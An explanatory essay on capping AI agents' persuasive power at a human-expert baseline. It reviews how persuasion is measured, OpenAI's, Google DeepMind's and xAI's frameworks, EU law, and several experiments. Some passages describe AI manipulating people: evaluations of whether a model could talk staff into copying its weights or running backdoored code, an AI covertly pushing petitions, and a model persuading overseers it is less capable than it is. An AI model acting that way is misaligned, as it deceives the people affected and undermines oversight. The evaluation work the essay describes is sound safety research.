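# Capping the persuasive power of AI agents at a human-expert baseline

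## What it would mean to cap AI persuasion at human level

A human-level cap on AI persuasion would be a rule that lets AI agents try to change people's minds, but no more effectively than skilled human advocates do. An AI agent here is a program that uses a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) to pursue a goal on someone's behalf and writes its own messages.

Suppose a café owner wants to close her street to cars and uses an AI agent to persuade her neighbours. One of them drives everywhere and opposes the closure. He and the agent exchange messages for a quarter of an hour, with the agent representing the café owner and nobody representing him. Under the cap, the agent could argue her case as persuasively as a good human campaigner would, but no more persuasively than that.

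Conversations of this kind already take place. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had an AI ask strangers to donate to Save the Children, in competition with professional fundraisers. They also cite reports that political campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The reason for a cap is much weaker when someone, unlike the neighbour, signs up for a weight-loss coach and wants the coach to be convincing, because the listener (the person whose mind the persuader is trying to change) is also the client.

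The worry behind the cap, as Hackenburg and colleagues describe it, is that access to the most powerful AI could come to decide contests that now depend on human motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) considered systems more persuasive than 99% of humans and feared that people's beliefs would then depend on the small group who run the machines. They took the possibility seriously because an AI can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, does not tire, and has no reputation to lose. They also saw reasons for doubt, since an AI has no face or first-hand experience and many people distrust new technology. The experiments of 2026 support the worry, at least for text conversation, where AI was more persuasive than expert humans. Human level seems a natural limit because people have always had to deal with persuaders of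 that strength, and have dealt with each other as rough equals.

### Strength and means

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by good or bad means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A cap limits how strong the influence is, while a ban on manipulation limits how it works, so an AI could easily comply with one and violate the other.

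*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines both rational persuasion and manipulation as output likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The definitions differ only in how the output persuades, and neither sets a threshold for how strong the persuasion must be. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the listener's decision-making.

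So if the café owner's agent invents accident statistics and the neighbour isn't persuaded, the agent has manipulated him, or tried to, while staying well below the cap. The agent would exceed the cap without manipulating anyone if it presented thirty true and relevant facts about traffic injuries and these changed the views of listeners like him more than any campaigner could.

Even if people object to manipulation rather than strength, limiting strength has a practical advantage, because strength can be tested without judging whether each sentence is manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain outside theory, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. But a limit on strength also restricts honest persuasion, which is a serious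 drawback. Anyone who thinks AI should be free to persuade people with facts, however strongly, will oppose the limit and want to police deception instead.

### How an experiment puts a number on persuasion

The cap requires a way to measure persuasive strength, and the standard tool is a randomized experiment. Researchers recruit listeners and ask each one to rate a statement, such as "this street should close to cars", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They then randomly assign each listener to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation on a neutral subject. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average, so any large gap between them at the end comes from the conversations.

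The control conversation accounts for shifts in ratings that are unrelated to persuasion. People reconsider when asked the same question twice, or drift towards the middle of the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues used a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic as their control. They did not tell listeners whether their partner was human or machine.

In an invented example, the control group ends at an average of 41, the listeners who talked with a human at 48, and those who talked with the AI at 52. The persuasive effect is the average change compared with the control group, so the human effect is 48 − 41 = 7 percentage points and the AI effect is 52 − 41 = 11. The difference is 4 points and the ratio is 11/7, or about 1.6. Because these are averages, an effect of 11 could mean that every listener moved a little, or that about one in nine moved from one end of the scale to the other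 while the rest didn't move at all.

The cap can now be written as an inequality:

E(AI) − E(human) ≤ m

E(AI) is the AI's persuasive effect, 11 in the example. E(human) is the human persuaders' effect on the same task, 7 in the example. The margin, m, is how far the AI's measured effect may exceed the humans' under the cap. The difference here is 4, so the AI complies if m is 5 but not if m is 3.

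A rule could instead limit the ratio, for example by requiring that the AI's effect be at most one and a half times the human one. The choice matters because the ratio depends on the control group's average. Had the control group ended at 45 rather than 41, the effects would have been 3 for the humans and 7 for the AI. The difference would still be 4, because the control average cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other, but the ratio would rise from 1.6 to 2.3. On subjects where humans have little persuasive effect, even a small difference produces a large ratio.

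These numbers are all estimates from a sample, and another sample would give slightly different ones. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Suppose each group in the example had 500 listeners and their final ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 4-point difference, from roughly 0.9 to 7.1.

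The estimate is within a margin of 5, but true differences of 6 or 7 are also compatible with the data. Whether this AI passes therefore depends on who has to prove what. If the developer has to prove compliance, the AI fails because the top of the interval is not below 5. If a regulator has to prove a breach, it passes because the bottom is not above 5. Larger samples help by narrowing the interval. Hackenburg and colleagues, who had about 1,000 conversations for most of their human groups and adjusted statistically for where each listener started, got intervals of about 1.5 points either side.

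### What the rule has to fix

The inequality is empty until someone fills in the following five things.

1. The outcome. It might be a rating straight after the conversation, a rating months later, a donation or a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes to policies in three of their studies, and in a fourth the share of a £1 bonus that people gave away. An AI could stay within a cap on attitudes and exceed one on donations.

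2. The human group. In the same experiments, ordinary online survey workers moved listeners by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, so a cap at "human level" would allow nearly twice as much persuasion under the second reading as under the first. There is also a choice between the group's average and its best members. The 99% that worried Burtell and Woodside is a point far up the distribution of human ability, a long way from its middle.

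3. The task. This covers the medium, the length, the subject, the audience and the preparation that persuaders get. The policy conversations in the 2026 experiments were typed exchanges between strangers with a median length of 14 minutes. Humans may do better, or worse, face to face, and a friend or a family doctor has a standing with the listener that no stranger has. A baseline from typed chat therefore tells a regulator little about the doorstep.

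4. The margin. At zero, sampling noise alone would put many harmless systems in breach. A very generous margin would leave a cap in name only.

5. The tester. Somebody has to recruit the humans, pay them enough to try hard, and choose the version of the AI and the instructions it runs under. A developer that tests its own product has an incentive to hire formidable humans, since a higher baseline raises the ceiling, and to enter its model in a sluggish configuration.

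A human-expert baseline is the persuasive effect of a particular group of skilled humans on a particular task, measured by a particular outcome. Unless all three are specified, "no more persuasive than an expert" has no definite meaning.

### Two choices about the form of the limit

A cap set by comparison with humans is a relative cap, while an absolute cap limits the size of the effect regardless of what humans achieve, for instance E(AI) ≤ 10. The AI in the invented example, at 11, breaks that absolute cap but would satisfy a relative cap with a margin of 5. On an easy subject, where human campaigners move people by 20 points, the relative cap lets the AI do the same, while the absolute cap limits it to 10. On a subject where human campaigners have no effect, a relative cap with a small margin allows the AI almost none, while the absolute cap still allows it 10 points. The relative cap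 also changes over time, because it allows AI to become more persuasive if human campaigners do.

The other choice is whether to limit how persuasive a model can be or how persuasive it is in a given conversation. A limit on ability would rule out any model that exceeds the baseline under the most effective instructions testers can find, while a limit on conduct would allow such a model if it stayed within the baseline when talking to the neighbour.

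Limits on conduct look gentler, but compliance with the cap cannot be checked in a single conversation. A persuasive effect is an average over many listeners, compared with others who had a different conversation. Nobody can observe what a particular listener would have thought without hearing from the agent, so nobody can say how many points the agent moved him or show that one conversation broke the rule. Policing individual conversations therefore requires an observable proxy, such as the length and pace of the messages, and evidence that the proxy tracks the effect.

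### Who has proposed it

No author appears to have worked out all five parts of such a rule. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to the measurement it would need, but they do not propose such a rule. In a 2023 safety policy, OpenAI graded its models' persuasive power partly against human writing, and other writers have suggested limits that resemble a human-level cap in some respect.

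Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, perhaps comes closest to such a cap. He uses "tripwire" to mean an ability that obliges a developer to have strong precautions in place, and to delay the model if they are not ready. One of his six is the ability to "dramatically increase the cost-effectiveness of professionalized persuasion", measured per dollar, for example by the number of people who change their vote. Like a relative cap, this compares AI with human professionals. But crossing the threshold triggers safeguards rather than a prohibition, and accounting for cost changes which AIs cross it. An AI might persuade exactly as well as a canvasser, at 7 points per conversation, but cost 20 pence instead of £20. It would satisfy even the strictest human-level cap, because the difference in the inequality is zero, yet each pound would buy a hundred times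 as much persuasion. A cap on strength per conversation does not limit the number of conversations, which may matter more for a political campaign.

Burtell and Woodside discuss prohibition, labels that identify AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, but not a limit on persuasive strength. They object to prohibition because nearly anything can persuade. Their example is the Thai government's support for Thai restaurants abroad, which it hopes will improve opinions of Thailand. A ban would therefore cover a large part of AI or leave large loopholes. A cap would cover less because it leaves ordinary persuasion alone, though whoever sets it would still have to decide which systems need testing. Bard (2023), in *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, called for a ban only on using persuasive AI on people who are deciding whether to take part in medical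 research. In the terms used here, that is close to an absolute cap of zero.

The online essay *Risks from AI persuasion* lists "don't build anything too competent at persuasion" as one option. It sets no human baseline for "too competent", but it describes two levels of competence. A moderately competent system might be a companion that, after some months, influences a person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, while its makers fully control the opinions it promotes. A highly competent system could talk to people who know it is an AI that may be lying, and about half of them would still trust it over their other sources for the next few days.

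Forum discussions of "superpersuasion", meaning persuasive power beyond that of any human, have produced longer scales. These run from the ordinary salesman through the charismatic leader to something like hypnosis and, at the top, complete control of a person's behaviour. People disagree about whether the highest levels are possible. A human-level cap would restrict AI long before anyone had to settle that, because an AI that in 15 minutes of typing moves strangers 4 points further than a campaigner does can already exceed it.

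## Human yardsticks in company rules and in law

The closest thing to a human-level cap that has been in force was a company policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It explained how the company would test its models for catastrophic risks, and which results would stop it from releasing a model or developing it further. The framework covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; models that act autonomously; and persuasion. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category. It defined most of the persuasion levels by comparison with what humans write and say.

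### OpenAI's four levels

| Rating | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the threshold | Consequence if the rating held after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already very common and have little impact | Release allowed |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Gives biased journalists, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scammers a big, cheap workforce of moderate skill | Release allowed |
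| High | Content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | No release, but development could continue |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A "superhuman persuasive threat", useful for controlling states and extracting secrets | No further development, apart from work on safety |

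The rule therefore capped persuasiveness somewhere below that of the most influential humans. A human-level cap would let a model equal the human baseline, but this rule barred the release of a model as persuasive as a country-wide change agent.

The reason is that a model could make persuasion cheap. OpenAI defined persuasive capability as the level of human persuasive content that a model could turn into a commodity. Strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes so much human effort, as in OpenAI's examples of a one-to-one grassroots conversation and a highly polished podcast. A model could produce everything up to its own level at almost no cost, so each rating depends on what would happen if anyone could have unlimited persuasion of that quality. Unlimited bad articles would change little, since the world has plenty already, but unlimited copies of the most influential person in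 the country could change a great deal, even if no copy was more persuasive than the original. Karnofsky's tripwire reflects the same worry, but he would measure cost-effectiveness directly, whereas OpenAI measured strength and assumed the cost would be low.

The wide gap between "medium" and "high" includes most skilled human persuaders. A professional fundraiser or an elite debater is more persuasive than a randomly chosen person but is not a country-wide change agent. OpenAI had no separate rating for a model that matched them, so such a model presumably stayed at medium, and could be released, until it reached high.

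A mock scorecard in OpenAI's framework supports this reading. It described an imaginary model, with X and Y in place of figures. Before safeguards, the model changed people's beliefs significantly more than humans did, both through political articles and as a long-term digital "friend". OpenAI still rated the model medium risk. If OpenAI would have rated real models the same way, the finding that AI out-persuades elite debaters in typed conversation would not by itself have blocked a release. OpenAI's rule was much looser than a cap at a human-expert baseline.

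The scorecard also mixed relative and absolute limits. Four of its nine checks compared the model with humans, on political articles, conversations with the digital friend, charitable donations and getting people to install a browser extension. Another four had no human comparison:

- how often phishing emails got employees to enter their login details;
- how many subtly dangerous research proposals a biology laboratory approved;
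- whether employees ran code containing a hidden backdoor;
- whether the model could talk any employee into trying to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The ninth looked at how many users used the model for political persuasion. The human comparisons tested whether the difference was statistically significant. That is a poor margin because significance depends on the number of listeners as well as the size of the difference.

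More fundamentally, nobody can measure a country-wide change agent the way experimenters measure a debater. OpenAI gave no example of such a person and no figure for their effect. A national campaigner's influence comes from fame, followers, an organisation and years of repetition, almost none of which is present in a 15-minute chat between strangers. The inequality therefore has no value for E(human) in the one comparison on which release depended. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and expected to refine them. In practice, it based its ratings partly on comparisons with human arguments from a Reddit debating forum, which are much easier to collect but come from a different group of people.

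### What the rating applied to

OpenAI planned to rate each model twice. The first rating was for the model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for misuse and given tailored prompts, to find the worst case. If this rating was high, OpenAI had to protect the model better against theft. The company would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. The second rating was for the model with safeguards, and it determined whether the model could be released.

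OpenAI worked through a hypothetical case. Its preparedness team reports that a newly trained model rates high on persuasion, and an internal advisory group accepts the evidence. The company holds the model back and secures it against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. The team adds safeguards until the model rates medium. An outside auditor confirms the result, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and the company releases the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and its board can reverse it.

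This is closer to a limit on conduct than on ability. OpenAI could release a model capable of swaying a country, as long as the released version did not do so. It also suggested that giving access only to trusted parties might count as a safeguard, which would leave the model just as persuasive but available to fewer people. OpenAI also tested its own models, which created a conflict of interest. It promised independent audits, but its advisory group or its leadership would decide how often they took place.

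### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, leaves out persuasion. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also missing from its list of "research categories", which are areas that OpenAI wants to study before it sets thresholds for them.

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criterion they fail, and the answer isn't obvious.

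Severity seems unlikely to explain why persuasion no longer qualifies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion qualified under the 2023 version, which used a similar definition but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands. Novelty also seems an unlikely reason. A risk is net new if the outcome could not have been achieved with the tools of about 2021 at the same scale, by the same actor or for the same cost. Strong persuasion at almost no cost looks like a clear example, and OpenAI was worried about it in 2023.

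The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a better explanation for the change. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who found the change reasonable, and who was unnamed because his employer had not authorized him to speak. He thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of helping someone carry out a chemical attack or a cyberattack. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation, that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable to qualify. A propaganda campaign takes time, and people can respond while it is under way.

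Mowshowitz accepts that this requirement makes some sense, because a harm that people can deal with after it starts needs less preparation. He objects that persuasion may be hard to reverse because the people who would have to reverse it have been persuaded not to. A model at OpenAI's old critical level could convince the people who talk to it that it is nowhere near that level. He thinks the problem starts well below critical, but he gives no evidence of where. The effects measured so far are shifts of a few points on a 100-point scale, which do not imply anything like this problem. Still, his case for continuing to test does not depend on the danger being close, since a preparedness framework is meant to identify risks before they arrive.

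### What OpenAI relies on instead

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (a published description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The framework itself adds that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cites OpenAI's work on standards for recording where digital content comes from and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

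These measures limit what people may use persuasion for, or help audiences recognise AI content, but none limits how persuasive an agent may be. If the café owner's campaign to close the street counts as political campaigning or lobbying, the restrictions apply even if her agent persuades nobody. They would not apply to an agent that sells kitchens with twice the persuasive effect of the best human salesman. The checks also come later, because an investigation of misuse begins once people are already using the model, whereas under the 2023 policy a bad test result could stop a release.

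Critics focused on the removal itself. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Her point also counts against any cap based on an average over adult survey-takers, which would miss that context too. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue.

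Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies dropping a risk just as their systems approach it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* gives this worry some support, reporting that recent OpenAI models had already reached medium on persuasion and that the next rating up would have blocked release. But medium and high were far apart, so a medium rating does not show that OpenAI was close to its own limit. The clearer loss is that, without the ratings, outsiders can no longer track how close its models are getting. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

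OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A tracked category can thus still delay a model's release at OpenAI, as persuasion could until 2025.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Mowshowitz had praised OpenAI's first framework for including persuasion, which he said other companies' similar frameworks lacked. Five months after OpenAI removed it, Google DeepMind added a similar category to its own safety policy. That policy is built around "critical capability levels", meaning abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. The version now in force, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and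 substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

This test requires the change in beliefs to be substantial, the capabilities to be manipulative and the harm to be severe. Its baseline is a world without generative AI, which a footnote uses to define "additional" harm. That world includes human fraudsters and propagandists, but the test compares amounts of harm, not the persuasiveness of models and humans. A model no more persuasive than a mediocre fraudster could therefore reach the level if criminals used it on ten million people, and one more persuasive than any human could stay below it if nobody could use that ability to cause severe harm.

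Google could still release a model that reaches the level to outside users, but it would first add safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body would have to approve. That body may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because it says the harm would develop slowly and society has defences. OpenAI may have stopped tracking persuasion altogether because the harm is slow, whereas Google kept the category.

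Google tests its models for harmful manipulation. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) described nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered simulated investment decisions and choices between dietary supplements, among other things, and the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI told to manipulate them, an AI not explicitly told to, or a baseline without AI. They also counted how often the models used manipulative tactics. King says Google bases its testing of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations. She mentions no human persuaders, however, and a study without them can't show whether an AI changes people's minds more than a skilled person would. She also separates rational persuasion from harmful manipulation, much as El-Sayed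 and colleagues do, so an honest AI would fall outside the category however persuasive it was.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has an assessment of harmful manipulation, next to weapons and cybersecurity. At least two large developers, then, were still testing for manipulation in 2026.

Outside researchers have instead tested whether models are willing to persuade at all. In August 2025 they found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models almost always tried when asked to argue for controversial or conspiratorial claims. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried about a quarter of the time. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* later reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had attempt rates near zero on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini's rate had risen. Refusing to recruit for terrorists makes a model safer, but the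 model may be just as persuasive as before on ordinary topics.

### European Union law

Unlike the company policies, the EU's AI Act is binding. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And this must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

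The article is mainly about how people are influenced and whether they are harmed. The word "appreciably", and the related requirement that the distortion be material, set a threshold for the strength of the influence. That threshold depends on how the same person would have decided with their judgement intact, and how well a human could have persuaded them is irrelevant. If the café owner's agent invents accident statistics, that is deception, but a neighbour who signs a petition as a result has hardly suffered significant harm, so the ban probably does not apply. If the agent uses thirty true facts, the ban does not apply however many people change their minds. The European Commission's guidelines on the article, also from February 2025, likewise leave lawful persuasion outside the ban, and describe it as open about its aims, accurate in its information and respectful of people's freedom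 to choose.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating how persuasive AI can be. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament complained that a draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The final text requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. It describes this risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists persuasion as a means of manipulation alongside deception and personalised targeting, so a model that greatly increases someone's ability to persuade can be a concern even if it doesn't lie. OpenAI signed the code a few months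 after dropping persuasion from its own framework, and so agreed to assess an overlapping risk.

None of these company policies or EU provisions caps AI's persuasive effect at the level measured in a group of humans. Only OpenAI's used a human yardstick, and OpenAI dropped it in 2025. One of the many AI bills before national and state legislatures may take another approach. The EU code would allow a human-expert baseline, because it lets developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk as long as these rest on measurable capabilities.

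## How persuasive strength is measured

Researchers measure persuasion in at least six ways, and the same AI can be well ahead of humans on one measure and level with them on another.

### Stated attitudes

Most studies compare listeners' ratings before and after a conversation, as in the café example. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the answers to three 0–100 questions about each policy, so that an odd reading of one question would matter less. Such ratings have the advantage of recording what listeners themselves think, rather than anyone's opinion of how good the arguments were.

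But it compares only the ratings at the start and the end. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked listeners for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. When they sorted 84 listeners by how their ratings changed, about half barely moved, while the rest moved a long way early on and then drifted part of the way back. The sample is small, and the sorting method divides any sample into groups, so the split may be less clean than it looks. Still, if people do react this differently, an average effect of 10 points describes hardly any of them.

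A rating is also a weak predictor of what someone will do. The café owner's neighbour might move from 30 to 45 on closing the street and still refuse to sign her petition. A friend who was already at 90 might sign after one conversation with no change in rating.

### Signatures and donations

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured opinions and actions in the same people. Their two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 UK adults. Each participant rated their support for a real petition and for the organisation behind it. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants then exchanged messages with an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the AI had instructions to get them to sign the petition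 without revealing that aim. In the control group, it talked about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

Afterwards, participants rated the petition again and could sign it. To sign, they had to enter a name and email address on the petition page and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted only people who completed every step as signers.

In the first experiment, the persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. They also gave 4.9 points more of their study bonus to the organisation, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave donations with it when given the option to switch to another charity. The AI had less success in getting participants to do a tedious task, clicking up to 100 times to raise money. It added 2.3 clicks, and that effect is not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded. In the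 second experiment, which used newer models and different instructions, the AI made people 19.7 points more likely to sign.

The effects on opinions did not predict the effects on signing. If people sign because their opinion has changed, the combinations of model and instructions that moved opinions most should also have produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. With so few data points, neither result rules out a moderate link. The usual formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

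The effect of giving people facts is better evidence. In the first experiment, prompts telling the AI to provide information about the issue increased support for the petition much more than other prompts (0.20 standard deviations against 0.07), but were no better at producing signatures. In the second, the same approach was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for signing, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI mix all the techniques. How much people said they had learned also correlated strongly with the change in their opinions (0.87 and 0.85), but not with signing.

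Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different processes. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The researchers checked and concluded that supporters' limited room to move on the rating scale did not fully explain this difference. The café owner's agent could therefore fill her petition by getting sympathetic neighbours to sign, even if it never won over an opponent.

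An AI can be under the cap on one outcome and over it on another. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, but Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers on both kinds of outcome, and AI led by 5.9 points on attitudes and 14.7 points on donations. If the cap allowed a lead of 10 points on each, AI would comply on attitudes and exceed the cap on donations, and neither confidence interval includes 10. The two results are in different units, since attitudes were measured on an agreement scale and donations in pennies of a £1 bonus. A regulator could set a different margin for each, but would then have to decide how large a change in opinion is as worrying as a given change in donations.

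An AI that argues from facts might change more minds than human campaigners but collect fewer signatures. Testers therefore have to give the AI the instructions that work best for the outcome they are measuring, because an AI instructed to win arguments may look harmless in a test of donations.

Behavioural measures also have limits. The actions in these experiments took minutes and required little of participants, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues do not know whether the effects would extend to something like vaccination. They compared their results with earlier petition experiments and found that their effects were as large as those of face-to-face canvassing, or larger in many cases. But the earlier experiments differed greatly from one another, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of size and cannot serve as a human baseline.

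### Win rates and odds

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one persuader beats another. OpenAI measured it by showing people two short political messages from different models and asking which was more persuasive. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), a report on its tests of the model, gives o1 a win rate of 47.1% against GPT-4o. In the *o3 mini system card* (January 2025), o1's win rate against GPT-4o was 53.3%. OpenAI used whichever version of GPT-4o was in public use, so the opponent may have changed between the tests.

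Two weaknesses of win rates are that they depend on the opponent and don't show the size of the advantage. A persuader that is slightly better every time wins 100% of comparisons, and raters could vote for either message even if neither changed anyone's mind.

Agreement can also be reported as odds, which are the number of people who agree divided by the number who don't. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of listeners who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 34% for the most successful human group. The odds are 48/52, or 0.92, for AI and 34/66, or 0.52, for the humans. AI's odds are about 1.8 times as high, although the difference in support is 14 percentage points.

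If a human gets 2% of listeners to sign something and an AI gets 3.5%, the AI's odds are again about 1.8 times the human's, but the difference is 1.5 percentage points. A cap on the ratio of the odds would treat these two AIs as equally strong. Odds are useful in statistics because they behave well near 0% and 100%, but working out how many minds an AI changes also requires the percentages.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

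When persuasion was part of its safety framework, OpenAI's main comparison with humans used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. A user posts an opinion and the reasons for it (in OpenAI's example, that visitors should take their shoes off by default), and others reply with counterarguments. If a reply changes the user's mind, they award it a "delta".

OpenAI collected posts from the forum and human replies that had been persuasive, and had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings. A model's score was the probability that a random reply from the model had a higher rating than a random human reply, so 50% meant parity. OpenAI called this score a percentile and said that clear superhuman performance would begin above the 95th percentile.

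No model reached it. In the September 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2, GPT-4o 78.1 and the release version of o1-preview 81.8. In December, OpenAI reported scores of roughly 80 to 90 for GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, and o3-mini scored in the same range a month later. OpenAI concluded that its models were persuasive at a human level but did not outperform top human writers, and rated them medium. OpenAI stopped counting the test towards release decisions in April 2025, when it published its first results under the framework that left persuasion out.

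The scores may have been too unstable for a threshold at 95. o1-mini scored about 69 in September and between 80 and 90 in December. OpenAI said results might differ slightly because it had used newer versions of GPT-4o and o1-preview, but did not mention o1-mini. If that model hadn't changed, its score rose by more than ten points for some other reason.

The word "percentile" is also misleading because it suggests a model's rank among human writers, while the score is an average over individual replies. A writer who beats every human reply half the time and is typical the other half would score 75, even though nobody on the forum can match their best work. Even the forum's best writers might therefore fall short of 95. If ratings followed a bell curve with the same spread for humans and AI, a score of 85 would mean that the average AI reply was 1.5 standard deviations above the average human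 one. A score of 95, OpenAI's threshold for "superhuman", would require a gap of 2.3 standard deviations, which is far more than a model needs to be better than most people.

Most importantly, the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply looked, and they were not the people it was meant to persuade. They did not report whether it had changed their own opinion. A model could therefore score well by writing what people expect a persuasive argument to look like.

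### Debates scored by judges

Quality ratings have the same limitation, but they allow a test in which each side answers the other. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B debate 20 experienced human debaters. The 100 debates were Oxford-style, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it, and each lasted six turns. Five raters read each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality.

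The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence, and about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing it was. With 100 debates, the 95% interval around the win rate is between ±4 and ±10 percentage points, depending on how often the five raters agreed. The result is therefore compatible with a modest lead for either the model or the humans.

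In contrast, AI clearly outperformed elite debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes. This may be partly because the debate used an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. The later experiments used models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The debate result is therefore weak evidence of how the best AI of late 2026 would perform.

The tasks also differ. In a debate, a skilled opponent rebuts the AI's claims, whereas listeners in the chat experiments heard only one persuader and had to think of any objections themselves. Judges and listeners also respond to different things. In the chats, persuasive effect rose with the number of factual claims, whether or not they were accurate. A judge scoring the quality of evidence may give no credit for a twentieth statistic, or may mark the speaker down for it, even though it shifts a listener's opinion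 a little further.

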